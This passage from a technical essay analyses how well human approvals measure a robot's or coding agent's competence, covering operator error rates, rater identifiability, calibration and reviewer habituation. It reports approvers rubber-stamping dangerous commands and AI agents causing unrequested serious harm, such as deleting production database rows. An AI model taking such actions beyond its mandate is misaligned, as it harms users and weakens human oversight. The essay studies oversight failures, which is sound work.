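A single C or d′ also hides that people know more about some things than others. In *The Expertise Problem*, Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022) let a teacher's β depend on the question. They simulated four teachers, each an expert on a different range of behaviors, and had a program learn two physical tasks from the teachers' comparisons. On a walking task, the average final score was 259 when a random teacher answered each question and 890 when the teacher with the highest β for that question answered. On a task of balancing a pole on a cart, the score rose from 396 to 756, but that result is less certain because there were only five runs and the standard deviations were above 330.

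Some comparisons fell outside every teacher's expertise. The researchers tried to avoid these by asking about pairs of similar behaviors, which raised the walking score slightly, to 950, but lowered the balancing score to 580. They suggest the program may have asked too many questions with uninformative answers. A robot that sent its operators only requests they found easy could have the same problem.

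The program also knew every teacher's β for every question, which Daniels-Koch and Freedman acknowledge would be impossible with real people. *Expertise Trees Resolve Knowledge Limitations in Collective Decision-Making* (2023) addresses the harder case, where the system has to learn who is good at what. It divides situations into regions and uses feedback on past decisions to learn a separate model of the experts for each region. The drawback is that smaller regions contain fewer answers, which makes pooling more important.

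### Choosing whom to ask

If operators differ, a robot can also choose between them. Freedman and colleagues study this as a *hidden utility bandit*, in which a program repeatedly chooses either to act, gaining something whose value it can't see, or to ask a teacher which of two items is better, possibly for a fee. The teachers share a goal but differ in β and may charge different fees.

*Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (2023) studied which teacher to ask when each teacher's β is known in advance. The newer method, *active teacher selection*, also decides when to ask. It keeps a belief about what everything is worth, simulates possible sequences of actions and questions, and picks the next step with the highest expected value after subtracting fees.

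In the main test, a program recommended conferences to a PhD student and could consult three professors, with β values of 0, 0.01 and 50. Each run lasted 1,000 steps, and there were 20 versions of the task. Active teacher selection earned more reward than programs that asked questions only during the first 50, 100 or 200 steps. When a random professor answered each question, the program usually failed to identify the best conference, as expected when two of the three professors were answering almost at random.

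Freedman and colleagues point out that a less reliable teacher can sometimes be more informative. Suppose the program knows that one type of paper is worth 5 and needs to find out whether another is worth 6 or 8. A professor with β = 50 will prefer the second type every time, whether it is worth 6 or 8. A professor with β = 0.5 will prefer it 62% of the time if it is worth 6 and 82% of the time if it is worth 8, so a few dozen answers would probably be enough to tell which value is right. But the noise has to be moderate. With β = 0.01, the two figures are 50.2% and 50.7%, and the program would need more than 10,000 answers.

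In another experiment, the program had to find the best vaccine, and the "teachers" were COVID-19 tests, from a $1.20 symptom survey to a $62 laboratory test. A program that never tested anyone scored slightly higher on average than active teacher selection because it saved the cost of testing, but it never learned which vaccine worked best. A robot that stopped asking for approval could look efficient for the same reason.

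The program needs to know each teacher's β here too. Freedman and colleagues show how to estimate it from a pair of items whose order is known. If a teacher picks the worse item with probability P, then ln(1/P − 1) equals β times the difference in value. This product is 2.2 for a teacher who is wrong 10% of the time and 0.85 for one who is wrong 30% of the time. Using the same pair for every teacher puts all the estimates on one scale. In simulations with true values of 0.01 and 1, the mean squared error was 0.061. That means a typical error of about 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is fairly rough, though Freedman and colleagues call it accurate.

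A later revision of Freedman and colleagues' paper cites a 2025 proof by Shirali and colleagues that no single Boltzmann model can represent a mixed group of Boltzmann-rational people. This is a good argument for separate models, but they can be unfair. Biased estimates may lead the robot to stop consulting certain groups of people, so Freedman and colleagues recommend checking for this. Their method also assumes that all teachers have the same goal, so it shares the Dawid–Skene model's problem with minority opinions.

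### Operators whose state changes

In the models described so far, each operator has fixed abilities. In *Shared Autonomy Systems with Stochastic Operator Models*, Costen, Rigter and colleagues (2022) let an operator's abilities change from moment to moment. They criticize earlier systems, including the competence-aware system of Basich and colleagues, for assuming that a human who takes control always performs perfectly.

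In the main example, a drone has to take a good photo at each of four places, using as little fuel as possible. Either a human or an autonomous controller can operate it. Each attempt succeeds with probability 0.9 with an alert human, 0.3 with a tired one, and 0.6 with the autonomous controller. The system isn't told whether the human is tired, so it estimates the probability of this and updates it after each attempt.

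Suppose the system is 80% sure that the human is alert. The human's chance of success is then 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78, which is better than the controller's 0.6, so the human takes the photo. It turns out blurred. An alert human fails 10% of the time and a tired one 70% of the time, so the probability that the human was alert falls to

(0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.36

The human may also have become tired during the attempt. In the model, the probability of this is 1 − (1/2)^(1/n), where *n* is the number of tasks after which an operator who started alert has an even chance of being tired. With n = 7, this is about 9%, which lowers the estimate to 0.33. The human's chance of success on the next photo is now 0.50, so the autonomous controller looks like the better choice.

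If the photo had been good, the estimate would have risen to 0.92 and then fallen to 0.84 to allow for fatigue, and the human would have stayed in control.

In this example, humans never recover from fatigue. Once the controller takes over, the system also gets no new evidence about them, so its estimate stays at 0.33. This resembles the problem with promoting a robot too early, except that here the human no longer gets a chance to prove the system wrong.

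Over 2,000 simulated flights, the system used less fuel than one that assumed fatigue sets in after a fixed number of tasks. The advantage was under 5% when both systems used the right figure for how quickly people tire. It was much larger when both assumed n = 7 and the human tired sooner, because the system that updated its belief detected the failures and stopped giving the human control.

Costen and colleagues also tested the method on the game Angry Birds, with two programs of different skill standing in for the human. The system could adapt usefully to either one, even when it started with a wrong estimate of how common skilled players were. But neither experiment involved a real person, and the system had accurate models of how each type of operator performs.

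A follow-up, *Multi-Robot Allocation of Assistance from a Shared Uncertain Operator* (Costen, Gautier and colleagues, 2024), studies several robots that share one operator of unknown ability. The robots bid for the operator's help, and a robot can bid more if helping it would reveal more about the operator. All the robots can then use what one learns about the operator. This could be useful for approvals as well, since a new robot could start with what the rest of the fleet has already learned about an operator.

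### Several operators in a competence-aware system

*Semi-Autonomous Systems with Contextual Competence Awareness* (Mahmud, Basich and Zilberstein, 2023) applies these ideas to the robot that asks for approval. It replaces the competence-aware system's single human authority with several different operators, whose states can change at random, and makes the robot's competence depend on the context. For example, a delivery robot might cross a busy road when an alert operator is supervising but wait if the only available operator is tired.

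In *An Introspective Approach for Competence-Aware Autonomy*, Basich reports that the contextual system keeps all the theoretical guarantees of the original and can represent strictly more situations.

However, those guarantees don't depend on whether the operators' answers are right. If the day operator is careful and the night operator approves everything, a system that models them separately may learn to act more freely at night. To avoid this, it also needs to learn that the night operator's approvals carry no information.

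### Watching an operator work and watching an operator approve

Costen and colleagues' method of tracking the operator's alertness would not easily let the robot do this, because it learns from what happens while the operator is in control. A blurred photo, for example, is direct evidence about the person who took it. When an operator only approves an action, the robot carries it out, and the result depends mainly on whether the robot's proposal was good.

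Suppose an alert operator has g = 0.95 and b = 0.10, a tired one approves 97% of everything, and 90% of the robot's proposals are good. The alert operator approves 86.5% of requests. If the robot is 80% sure that the operator is alert, one approval lowers this only to 78%, whereas one blurred photo lowered it to 36%. An approval followed by a bad result would lower it to 29%, but the approval doesn't include the result.

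Ten approvals in a row would lower the probability that the operator is alert to 56%, leaving aside any change in the operator's state. But this calculation treats the robot's competence as known to be 0.9. If it were 0.99, an alert operator would also approve nearly everything, and the same ten approvals would lower the probability only to 75%. Inferring from approvals whether the operator is alert therefore requires knowing the robot's competence, which the robot was using the approvals to estimate.

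## Whether approvals alone can separate a careless operator from a competent robot

If the log contains fewer independent quantities than there are unknowns, more approvals won't show whether the operator is careful or the robot is competent. A different kind of data sometimes will, and comparing the number of independent quantities with the number of unknowns shows which kinds could work.

### Counting observations and unknowns

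A log with one operator gives one number, the approval rate *q*, for three unknowns: *c*, *g* and *b*. If two operators judge the same actions, each action gets one of four patterns of answers. The four frequencies add up to 1, so only three are independent. But the second operator adds another *g* and *b*, which makes five unknowns.

Doctors face the same problem when they want to know how often a diagnostic test is wrong and have no perfect test to compare it with. Walter and Irwig (1988), in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, count the cases like this:

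| Operators who judge every action | Independent frequencies | Unknowns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 15 | 9 |

In general, *R* operators give 2^R − 1 frequencies for 2R + 1 unknowns, so three operators are the minimum.

Two operators really can leave the question open. Here are two robots, each with a pair of equally careful operators:

| | Good robot | Poor robot |
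|---|---|---|
| Robot competence, *c* | 98% | 80% |
| Each operator's *g* | 96.4% | 99.9% |
| Each operator's *b* | 26.4% | 75.4% |
| Each operator approves | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Both approve | 91.2% | 91.2% |
| Both reject | 1.2% | 1.2% |

The two logs look the same no matter how long they get. But in 1,000 proposals, the good robot's operator approves about 5 bad actions, while the poor robot's operator approves about 151.

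A third operator with the same rates would reveal the difference. The three operators would unanimously reject about 8 in 1,000 of the good robot's actions, but only 3 in 1,000 of the poor robot's. The good robot's operators each recognize most bad actions, so they often reject the same ones. The poor robot's operators each catch only a quarter of the bad actions, so all three rarely catch the same one.

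Having as many frequencies as unknowns doesn't guarantee a solution, because some frequencies may be redundant. *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables* (Allman, Matias and Rhodes, 2008) uses a theorem by Kruskal to show that three answers do determine the unknowns, except in special cases and "up to label swapping".

Label swapping means exchanging "good" and "bad" throughout. The log of the good robot in the table would look the same if 98% of its actions were bad and its operators approved 96.4% of the bad actions and 26.4% of the good ones. Collecting more answers or adding more operators cannot rule this out. We have to add an assumption, such as that one particular operator approves good actions more often than bad ones. Assuming this about one operator is enough, because we can then tell from the others' answers whether they tend to agree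 or disagree with that operator.

### What agreement between operators measures

The covariance of two operators' approvals is the rate at which both approve, minus the rate we would expect if their answers were unrelated. If both judge the same actions and make their errors independently, both approve with probability c·g₁·g₂ + (1 − c)·b₁·b₂. Subtracting the product of their approval rates, q₁·q₂, and collecting terms gives

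covariance = c(1 − c)(g₁ − b₁)(g₂ − b₂)

The covariance is therefore the product of the two operators' discriminations and a factor that depends only on the robot. For the careful operator A and the somewhat less careful operator B from the earlier example, with c = 0.8, it is 0.16 × 0.85 × 0.70 = 0.095. They both approve the same action 9.5 percentage points more often than they would if their approvals were independent.

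For operator C, who approves 97% of everything, g − b is zero, so C's covariance with anyone is zero. If the log shows that A and B agree more often than chance predicts, but C agrees with each of them only as often as chance predicts, then C is the careless one. If there are only two operators and their approvals have no covariance, at least one is probably careless, but the log doesn't show which.

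So C also doesn't count toward the three operators needed. C's answers show C's own rates, both 97%, but add no information about the actions. That leaves A and B, whose answers give three frequencies for five unknowns. A company with three reviewers, one of whom approves actions without checking them, is in the same position as a company with two.

With three informative operators, the solution is explicit. Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, take the three covariances, C₁₂, C₁₃ and C₂₃, and a three-way version, *T*. To get *T*, multiply the three operators' deviations from their own approval rates for each action, and average the products. Then

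T² / (C₁₂·C₁₃·C₂₃) = (1 − 2c)² / (c(1 − c))

The discriminations cancel, so the result depends only on the robot. It is 47 for the good robot in the table and 2.25 for the poor one. The equation has two solutions, *c* and 1 − c, and the rule against label swapping rules out one. Each operator's discrimination then follows from the covariances, and *g* and *b* follow from the discrimination and the approval rate.

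Pairs of operators are easier to arrange than trios, and Ibrahim and colleagues show that pairwise agreement takes fewer joint answers to estimate than three-way agreement. But the good and poor robots produce identical pairwise figures, and would still do so with ten such operators. The method of Ibrahim and colleagues avoids this problem by assuming that the group includes specialists. For approvals, this means that at least one operator almost never approves a bad action and at least one almost never rejects a good one.

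### Two operators and two kinds of task

If a third operator isn't available, a second kind of task can take their place. Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, apply two imperfect tests to two groups of people, one with a higher rate of disease. Each group gives three frequencies, for a total of six, which matches the number of unknowns: two error rates for each test and the share of sick people in each group.

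Their example compares two skin tests for tuberculosis, the Mantoux test and the newer Tine test, in 555 people from a school district study and 1,322 from a sanatorium study. From the test results alone, Hui and Walter estimated that 2.7% of the first group and 71.7% of the second had the disease, and that the Mantoux test missed 3.4% of cases and the Tine test 3.1%. The sanatorium researchers had also given both tests to 362 patients whose tuberculosis was confirmed by laboratory culture. Among those patients, the Mantoux test missed 3.0% and the Tine test 3.3%, close to the estimates.

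For a robot, the two groups could be two kinds of task at which it is not equally good. Suppose it is right 90% of the time at doors and 50% of the time at crosswalks, and operators A and B judge both:

| | Doors | Crosswalks |
|---|---|---|
| A approves | 86.5% | 52.5% |
| B approves | 83.0% | 55.0% |
| Both approve | 77.15% | 43.75% |

Someone who sees only these six numbers can work out everything else:

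1. A's approval rate is 34 points higher at doors, and B's is 28 points higher. Each difference is the operator's discrimination times the same difference in competence. B's discrimination is therefore 28/34, or 0.82, of A's.
2. The covariance is 0.0536 at doors and 0.1488 at crosswalks. Dividing by 0.82 (more exactly, 28/34) turns each into c(1 − c)(g − b)² for operator A alone, which is 0.065 at doors and 0.181 at crosswalks.
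3. This quantity also equals (q − b)(g − q). So (0.865 − b)(g − 0.865) = 0.065 and (0.525 − b)(g − 0.525) = 0.181. If *g* is larger than *b*, the only solution is g = 0.95 and b = 0.10.
4. Competence is (q − b)/(g − b), which gives 0.9 for doors and 0.5 for crosswalks. B's rates follow in the same way.

The method depends on five conditions:

- The robot's competence differs between the two kinds of task. If it is the same, step 1 divides zero by zero, and if it is nearly the same, small sampling errors make large differences to the answer.
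- Both operators are informative.
- Each operator's *g* and *b* are the same for both kinds of task.
- The operators' errors are independent once we know whether the action is good.
- A rule prevents label swapping. Hui and Walter assume that the standard test is better than chance.

The assumption of equal error rates seems the most doubtful for human operators, who may well look more carefully at a crosswalk than at a door. Suppose two operators each approve 95% of good actions everywhere, but 10% of bad actions at crosswalks and 50% at doors. The method then estimates the robot's competence at doors as 97% when it is actually 90%, so it counts only about a quarter of the bad actions there. The model still fits the six frequencies perfectly because it has six unknowns, so the fit can't reveal the error.

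Medical tests can have the same problem. Walter and Irwig describe research on schistosomiasis, a parasitic disease, which assumed that infections are heavier where the disease is more common, so the test misses fewer of them there. Similarly, a robot's mistakes may be more obvious on the tasks it does worst. *Evaluating Diagnostic Tests With Near-Perfect Specificity*, which plans a trial of a tuberculosis test for cattle, considers assuming that the test works equally well in vaccinated and unvaccinated animals. That assumption would cut the sample from about 80,000 to 40,000. But if it were wrong, the saving would be spurious, because the shared estimate would be too high for one group and too low for the other.

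### Mistakes that operators share

Independence of errors matters whether we use a third operator or a second kind of task. Suppose 100 of a robot's 1,000 proposals are bad, and 50 of those are icy crossings that look safe to everyone. Operators treat the icy crossings just as they treat good actions, so the log is the same as it would be for a robot with only 50 bad proposals, and the calculation gives a competence of 95% instead of 90%. Adding operators doesn't help if they can't see the ice either. Under these methods, an action counts as good if operators as a group tend to treat it as good.

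Walter and Irwig expect most shared errors to be in the same direction, because people with similar training tend to misjudge the same cases. The operators then agree more often than they would if their errors were independent, and their error rates look lower than they are. An operator who doesn't share the others' mistakes may even look like the worst of the group.

A fourth operator lets us test for this, because there are then 15 frequencies and only nine unknowns. If no values of the unknowns fit all 15, some assumption is wrong. But Walter and Irwig warn that the test may miss real problems. A poor fit could also have another cause, such as an operator who improved during the study. The test also wouldn't detect the icy crossings, because the model fits that log perfectly.

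### When the robot is nearly perfect

The covariance contains the factor c(1 − c), which is 0.16 when c = 0.8 and 0.0099 when c = 0.99. As the robot approaches perfection, the covariance of careful operators approaches zero because there are hardly any bad actions for them to agree about. The covariance of careless operators is zero however competent the robot is.

Two operators who each approve 95% of good actions and 15% of bad ones have a discrimination of 0.8. Their covariance is 0.0099 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.0063 when c = 0.99, compared with 0.1024 when c = 0.8. If both review the same 1,000 actions at c = 0.99, 10 of the actions are bad. The operators both reject about 10 actions, made up of about 7 bad ones and, by coincidence, 2 or 3 good ones. Two operators who each rejected 5.8% of actions at random would have the same approval rates, but would reject only about 3 of the same actions.

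Telling these pairs apart takes roughly 1,000 jointly reviewed actions by the usual statistical standards (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect). With c = 0.8, it would take about 30. Measuring the covariance to within a quarter of its value when c = 0.99 would take about 12,000.

False alarms are part of the difficulty, because two operators can reject the same good action by chance. If operators never rejected a good action, a single shared rejection would be strong evidence that both were looking. Even then, if each missed 20% of bad actions, a shared rejection would occur only once in about 156 actions, and it would take about 470 joint reviews to have a 95% chance of seeing one.

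Common measures of agreement have the same problem. Walter and Irwig point out that kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, falls when nearly all cases are of one type, even if the observers are just as accurate. For the two operators here, kappa is 0.62 when c = 0.8 and 0.12 when c = 0.99. A manager who saw kappa fall as the robot improved might conclude that the operators had stopped paying attention.

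The estimates can be very uncertain even when the reviewers are experts. Walter and Irwig report on three experienced readers who each examined chest X-rays of 1,692 asbestos workers for thickening of the membrane around the lungs. The model's estimates were that 5.4% of the men had it, which corresponds to a robot that is right about 95% of the time, and that the readers missed 24%, 36% and 25% of the cases. But the standard errors of the three miss rates were 11, 17 and 12 percentage points, so the first reader might have missed almost none of the cases or nearly half. Walter and Irwig add that two of the readers may have shared errors, which would make the third look worse. A robot's owner estimating *b*, the operators' rate of approving bad actions, would face the same uncertainty even if three careful people reviewed every action.

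### Asking the same operator again

Showing one operator the same request several times would be cheaper, and could work for some operators. Three answers from one person contain zero, one, two or three approvals, which gives three independent frequencies for the three unknowns *c*, *g* and *b*. Similarly, Walter and Irwig give three as the minimum number of uses when doctors repeat a single diagnostic test whose error rates stay the same. An operator who tries to judge each request but sometimes misreads the screen might come close to meeting these conditions.

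An operator who always approves will approve all three times, whether the action is good or bad and however competent the robot is. An operator who approves 97% of requests at random will occasionally change their answer, but the changes have nothing to do with the action. In either case *g* equals *b*, so *c* drops out of the formula and can't be estimated. Repeating the request doesn't help, because repetition only averages out random errors in a judgment, and these operators aren't judging the action.

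Repeated answers can also make a careless operator look careful, because people remember their earlier answers and have habits. For example, an operator who rejects any request with a long description and approves the rest will give the same answers every time. Their two sets of answers will have a high covariance, so the formula would give a high estimate of their discrimination.

For this reason, statistical methods generally don't count a person's agreement with themselves as evidence. Ibrahim and Fu need to know how often two independent judgments by the same person would match. They say nobody can observe this, so they calculate it from that person's agreement with two other people and those two's agreement with each other.

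### What the robot's own confidence adds

A robot with two operators may not need to find two kinds of task, because it can sort its proposals by how confident it is in them. Hanada and Futami use this idea to study *calibration*, which is how well a model's predicted probabilities match how often it is right. If a calibrated robot gives each of many actions an 80% chance of being acceptable, about 80% of them are. Checking this normally requires correct labels, but they want to do it with only the answers of unreliable people. They face the same ambiguity as a robot with a high approval rate. If people say "yes" more often than the model predicts, either the model is underconfident or the people say "yes" too easily.

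They prove that one person's answers are generally not enough, even together with the model's scores. In their example, the scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the share of "yes" answers rises steadily from 35% at the lowest score to 65% at the highest. In the terms used here, the operator might have g = 0.8 and b = 0.2, with the robot's true competence rising from 25% to 75%, or g = 0.9 and b = 0.1, with competence rising from 31% to 69%. Both explanations fit the answers exactly, as do infinitely many others, but the robot's average calibration error is 12.5 percentage points in the first case and 15.6 in the second.

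Hanada and Futami's method for two people splits the cases into a high-score and a low-score group and treats these as Hui and Walter's two populations, which again gives six frequencies for six unknowns. The scores don't have to be calibrated, but the true success rates in the two groups must differ. The method could therefore work even with an overconfident robot, if the robot is right more often when it is more confident.

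The answers alone are enough if at least three people are informative and we know that a particular one of them is more likely to say "yes" when "yes" is correct. Any others may be careless, and the method will still estimate their rates. Hanada and Futami also prove that, under further technical conditions, the error of the best-fitting estimates shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of cases, so four times as many joint reviews would halve it.

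In a test on census data about income, with simulated annotators, the original model had a calibration error of 6.6 percentage points. Adjusting its scores to match the annotators' average answers increased the error to 9.2 points, while the corrected version of the same method reduced it to 0.8.

The simulated annotators met the method's assumptions, but uncorrected answers were also misleading in a test on photographs labeled by real people. Adjusting the scores to match the average answer reduced the apparent error from 2.8 points to 0.5 but increased the error measured against the reference labels. A robot that tunes its confidence to match its approval rate could likewise appear to improve while getting worse.

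The method assumes that, once we know whether a case is good, a person's error rates don't depend on the model's score. This will often be false for robots. If the robot displays its confidence next to each request, operators may approve the confident ones with little scrutiny. They would then approve more bad actions in the high-confidence group, which is the same mistake as in the example with doors and crosswalks, and the method would overstate the robot's competence where the robot is most confident. A designer who uses this method should probably hide the score from the operators.

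### When the operator's goal is also unknown

All these results depend on assumptions about operators, such as that each has two fixed error rates. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what a machine could learn about a person from behavior alone if it knew exactly what the person would do in every possible situation.

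They describe a person as a combination of a *reward function*, which says what the person wants, and a *planner*, which turns wants into actions and contains all of the person's biases and mistakes. The machine sees only the resulting behavior and has to work out the other two. The argument that it can't goes as follows:

1. Any goal is compatible with any behavior. Whatever the person does, we can pick any reward function and pair it with a planner that ignores it and produces that behavior anyway.
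2. A natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation, which is Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates the planner and the reward function.
3. Any explanation has to reproduce the behavior, so it can't be much simpler than a description of the behavior itself.
4. Some absurd explanations are hardly longer than that description. One is that the person wants nothing and just behaves this way. Another is that the person is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what they do. A third is that the person wants the opposite and always picks the worst option. Each takes a description of the behavior and adds a few lines of code.
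5. If we take a sensible explanation and reverse both the goal and the planner, we get the same behavior from a program of about the same length. Simplicity therefore can't tell what a person wants from its exact opposite.
6. A sensible explanation also has to specify which actions are mistakes and how bad they are. This takes information that isn't in the behavior, so the sensible explanation is longer than the absurd ones, and Occam's razor counts against it.

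For an operator who approves everything, the absurd explanations in step 4 are that the operator doesn't care what the robot does, wants every action to go ahead, or wants every action blocked and always presses the wrong button. Only the last sounds absurd. Indifference fairly describes a careless approver, and someone with a near-perfect robot might well want every action to go ahead.

Step 5 is a more general form of the label-swapping problem. It is worse than the trade-off between β and the scale of the reward, because it reverses the person's preferences. Watching the person in more situations can't help either, since the machine already has their behavior in every situation.

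The first five steps hold if the programming language can express simple operations, such as reversing a sign, in a few lines. Armstrong and Mindermann present the sixth as a conjecture. They support it by noting that people from different cultures disagree about what counts as rational, and that people's reports of their own values change with the order of the questions. This evidence makes it plausible that judgments of rationality contain a lot of extra information, but the conjecture would be false if there were a short rule that nobody has found yet.

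Armstrong and Mindermann give the main reply themselves: the result is "no reason for despair". People constantly judge each other's goals and mistakes, and they often agree. The theorem implies that they can't reach these judgments from behavior and simplicity alone, so they must share assumptions about what people want and how they go wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions*, and hope that a few modest ones, together with enough data, will let a machine infer the rest.

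When three informative operators make independent errors, their approvals leave two opposite explanations. Assuming that one of the operators approves good actions more often than bad ones is enough to choose between them. This assumption is modest, but no log could prove it. The robot's owner can also avoid part of the problem by defining some unacceptable actions directly, such as hitting a wall, so that nobody has to infer from approvals whether the operator dislikes collisions. This is harder for courtesy or comfort, because what counts as acceptable depends partly on the operator's wishes.

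For a single operator, modest assumptions help less. Assuming that *g* is greater than *b* rules out an operator who approves bad actions more often than good ones, but not a nearly careless one, whose *b* is just below *g*. To calculate the robot's competence *c* from the approval rate *q*, we would need to know both *g* and *b*, since *c* = (*q* − *b*)/(*g* − *b*). With *q* = 0.95 and *g* = 0.97, the robot's competence is 97% if the operator approves 30% of bad actions, and 71% if they approve 90%.

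Armstrong and Mindermann also suggest looking at how a person reaches a decision. In their example, Alice has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want to win money and have judged from the cards that she is probably ahead. Or she may be in love with Bob, want him to win, and have judged from his confidence that his hand is better. These opposite goals lead to the same call, but examining the steps of her reasoning would tell them apart. Approvals pose the same problem, because the log records the operator's answer but not whether they read the request.

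## Whether operators stay equally careful as the robot improves

Every model above that estimates an operator's error rates from past answers assumes that the same rates will hold for future answers. That assumption fails if operators check less carefully as the robot's failures become rarer. The robot's competence and the operators' carelessness would then increase together, and both would raise the approval rate.

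Suppose 80% of a robot's proposals are good, and a company finds that its operator approves 95% of the good ones (g = 0.95) and 10% of the bad ones (b = 0.10). The operator lets through 20 bad actions per 1,000 proposals. If the robot improves until 98% of its proposals are good and the operator stays as careful as before, only 2 bad actions per 1,000 get through. But if the operator starts approving bad actions as readily as good ones, 19 get through, almost as many as before, even though the robot makes a tenth as many mistakes.

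The approval rate is 93.3% in the first case and 95.0% in the second. A robot that still used the old error rates would infer from 95.0% that all its proposals are good, because (0.95 − 0.10)/(0.95 − 0.10) = 1.

### Justified trust and habituation

People may approve more often because experience has shown them that the robot deserves it, which is justified trust. Or they may have said yes so often that it has become a reflex, which is habituation. The two explanations make different predictions:

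| | Justified trust | Habituation |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate if the robot gets no better | Stays the same | Rises |
| Share of approved actions that turn out badly | Falls | Rises, unless the robot also improves |
| Chance of stopping an obviously bad action | Stays about the same | Falls |
| Effort per check | May fall | Falls |

Effort is the easiest of these to measure but the least useful, because a sensible person spends less time checking a robot that rarely fails.

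A higher false-approval rate isn't proof of habituation either. By the formula for the best cutoff, the strict expert with d′ = 3 should become more lenient as the robot improves, because an action that looks doubtful is then more likely to be fine. When *c* rises from 0.80 to 0.98, the best cutoff moves from 0.5 to −0.33, and *b* rises from 2% to 12%. Fewer bad actions get through overall (about 2.4 per 1,000 instead of 4.6), and the operator blocks far fewer good ones. The operator is still paying full attention, but a robot that still assumed b = 2% would misjudge how strongly each approval indicates that an action is good.

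Such a shift mostly affects borderline cases. An attentive operator would still stop an obviously dangerous action, so checking whether operators stop one is a fairly direct test of habituation.

### A dangerous command among routine ones

Anthropic reported a test of this kind in August 2026. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a specially built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm because only the text had changed.

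Only 143 testers (13.6%) blocked the command, so *b* was about 86%. The catch rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode, Anthropic's automated check, blocked 89% of the same commands regardless of session length.

Suppose the testers approved 97% of harmless commands, which is the approval rate for all prompts in production. An approval would then multiply the odds that a command is harmless by 0.97/0.864, or 1.12. After 50 prompts the factor would be 1.02, so approvals like these contain almost no information about the robot.

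Justified trust doesn't explain the decline well. Fifty harmless prompts are a good reason to expect the next one to be harmless, but not to approve an obviously dangerous command after reading it. The testers had probably stopped reading the prompts. But habituation during the session can't explain most of the misses, since about 83% of testers approved the command even early in the session. These testers may have brought the habit from their own work, or they may not have cared what happened in a test environment.

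Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline comes from comparing different people, not the same people over time. Anthropic doesn't report whether it chose the position of the command at random, or how many testers had already seen 50 prompts. If people who click quickly see more prompts, part of the decline reflects differences between testers rather than the effect of seeing more prompts. One answer per person is also too few to estimate an individual tester's *b*.

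The result could understate or overstate how careful people are when working on their own projects. Programmers have more to lose on their own machines and know which files matter, but the testers knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more careful. Users are also much more likely to reject the agent's plans than its commands, so a false-approval rate measured on commands may be much too high for plans.

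Anthropic also had an AI model grade the harm in real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. So people do approve harmful actions on real projects. But these figures don't measure *b*, because users chose their own mode and flagged sessions are unusual. Anthropic was also arguing for making auto mode the new default, so it had an interest in showing that manual review works badly.

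The overall approval rate also seems to have risen, from 93% in an earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, to 97% in August. The rejection rate therefore fell by more than half, and either explanation could account for this.

The Decoder reported on Anthropic usage data from February 2026 in which new users let the agent run without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in over 40%. Yet the interruption rate also rose with experience, from 5% to 9%. This looks more like a move from approving every step to watching and stepping in than like habituation, although harder tasks could also lead to more interruptions.

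### Reviews of AI-written code

Two studies from 2026 looked for habituation over months of real work. Both used AIDev, a public dataset of pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) that AI agents submitted on GitHub. A reviewer can approve a pull request, request changes, or just comment.

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) covers 11,429 reviews of these pull requests, made over about seven months by 400 people who each reviewed at least 10. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second. Between the first and last tenths, it rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, while requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Of the reviewers, 52% became more approving and 28% became less so.

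The change differed by agent:

| Agent | Reviewers | Approval in first half | Change, in points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 241 | 28.1% | +9.1 | +5.8 to +12.3 |
| Devin | 95 | 33.0% | +3.8 | −0.8 to +8.3 |
| Codex | 51 | 35.5% | +1.8 | −6.4 to +9.6 |
| Cursor | 18 | 39.8% | −1.4 | −14.8 to +10.3 |

Only Copilot's interval excludes zero, so an improvement in Copilot could explain much of the overall rise. Yu and colleagues reply that among people who reviewed several agents, approval rose by similar amounts for Copilot (9.8 points), Codex (9.4) and Devin (8.7), which suggests that the reviewers had changed. But this comparison uses only 75 reviewer-agent pairs, and Yu and colleagues call it underpowered.

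Yu and colleagues' main argument for habituation is that reviewers put in less effort. The average number of comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review, and the number of words from 18.6 to 13.5. Reviewers whose approval rate rose most also tended to cut their comments most (a correlation of −0.56). Yu and colleagues argue that reviewers with justified trust would approve more but inspect just as thoroughly, so the drop in comments points to habituation.

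This inference is weak because comments depend on the code as well as on effort. A reviewer who reads every line and writes one comment per problem will write 22% fewer comments if the code has 22% fewer problems, and will also approve more often. We would therefore expect the same correlation if agents had improved more in some projects than in others. "Comment" and "approve" are also competing outcomes, so the two measures are likely to move in opposite directions whatever the cause.

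The approval-rate equation shows that either better pull requests or less careful review could produce the same rise. If half of pull requests are good, and reviewers approve 50% of good ones and 10% of bad ones, the approval rate is 30%. It would rise to 37% if the share of good pull requests grew from 50% to about 67%, or if reviewers started to approve 24% of bad ones.

Yu and colleagues also tried to rule out other causes. Pull requests did not get smaller over the period. In separate regressions for 343 reviewers, approval rose with the number of reviews a person had done and hardly at all with the calendar date, which is some evidence against a general improvement in the agents as the cause. But each person's experience increases with the date, and half the reviewers had done 17 reviews or fewer, so the regressions had little data to separate the two. Reviewers may also have learned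 to give the agents better instructions. The code would then improve with the reviewer's experience, and more approvals would be justified.

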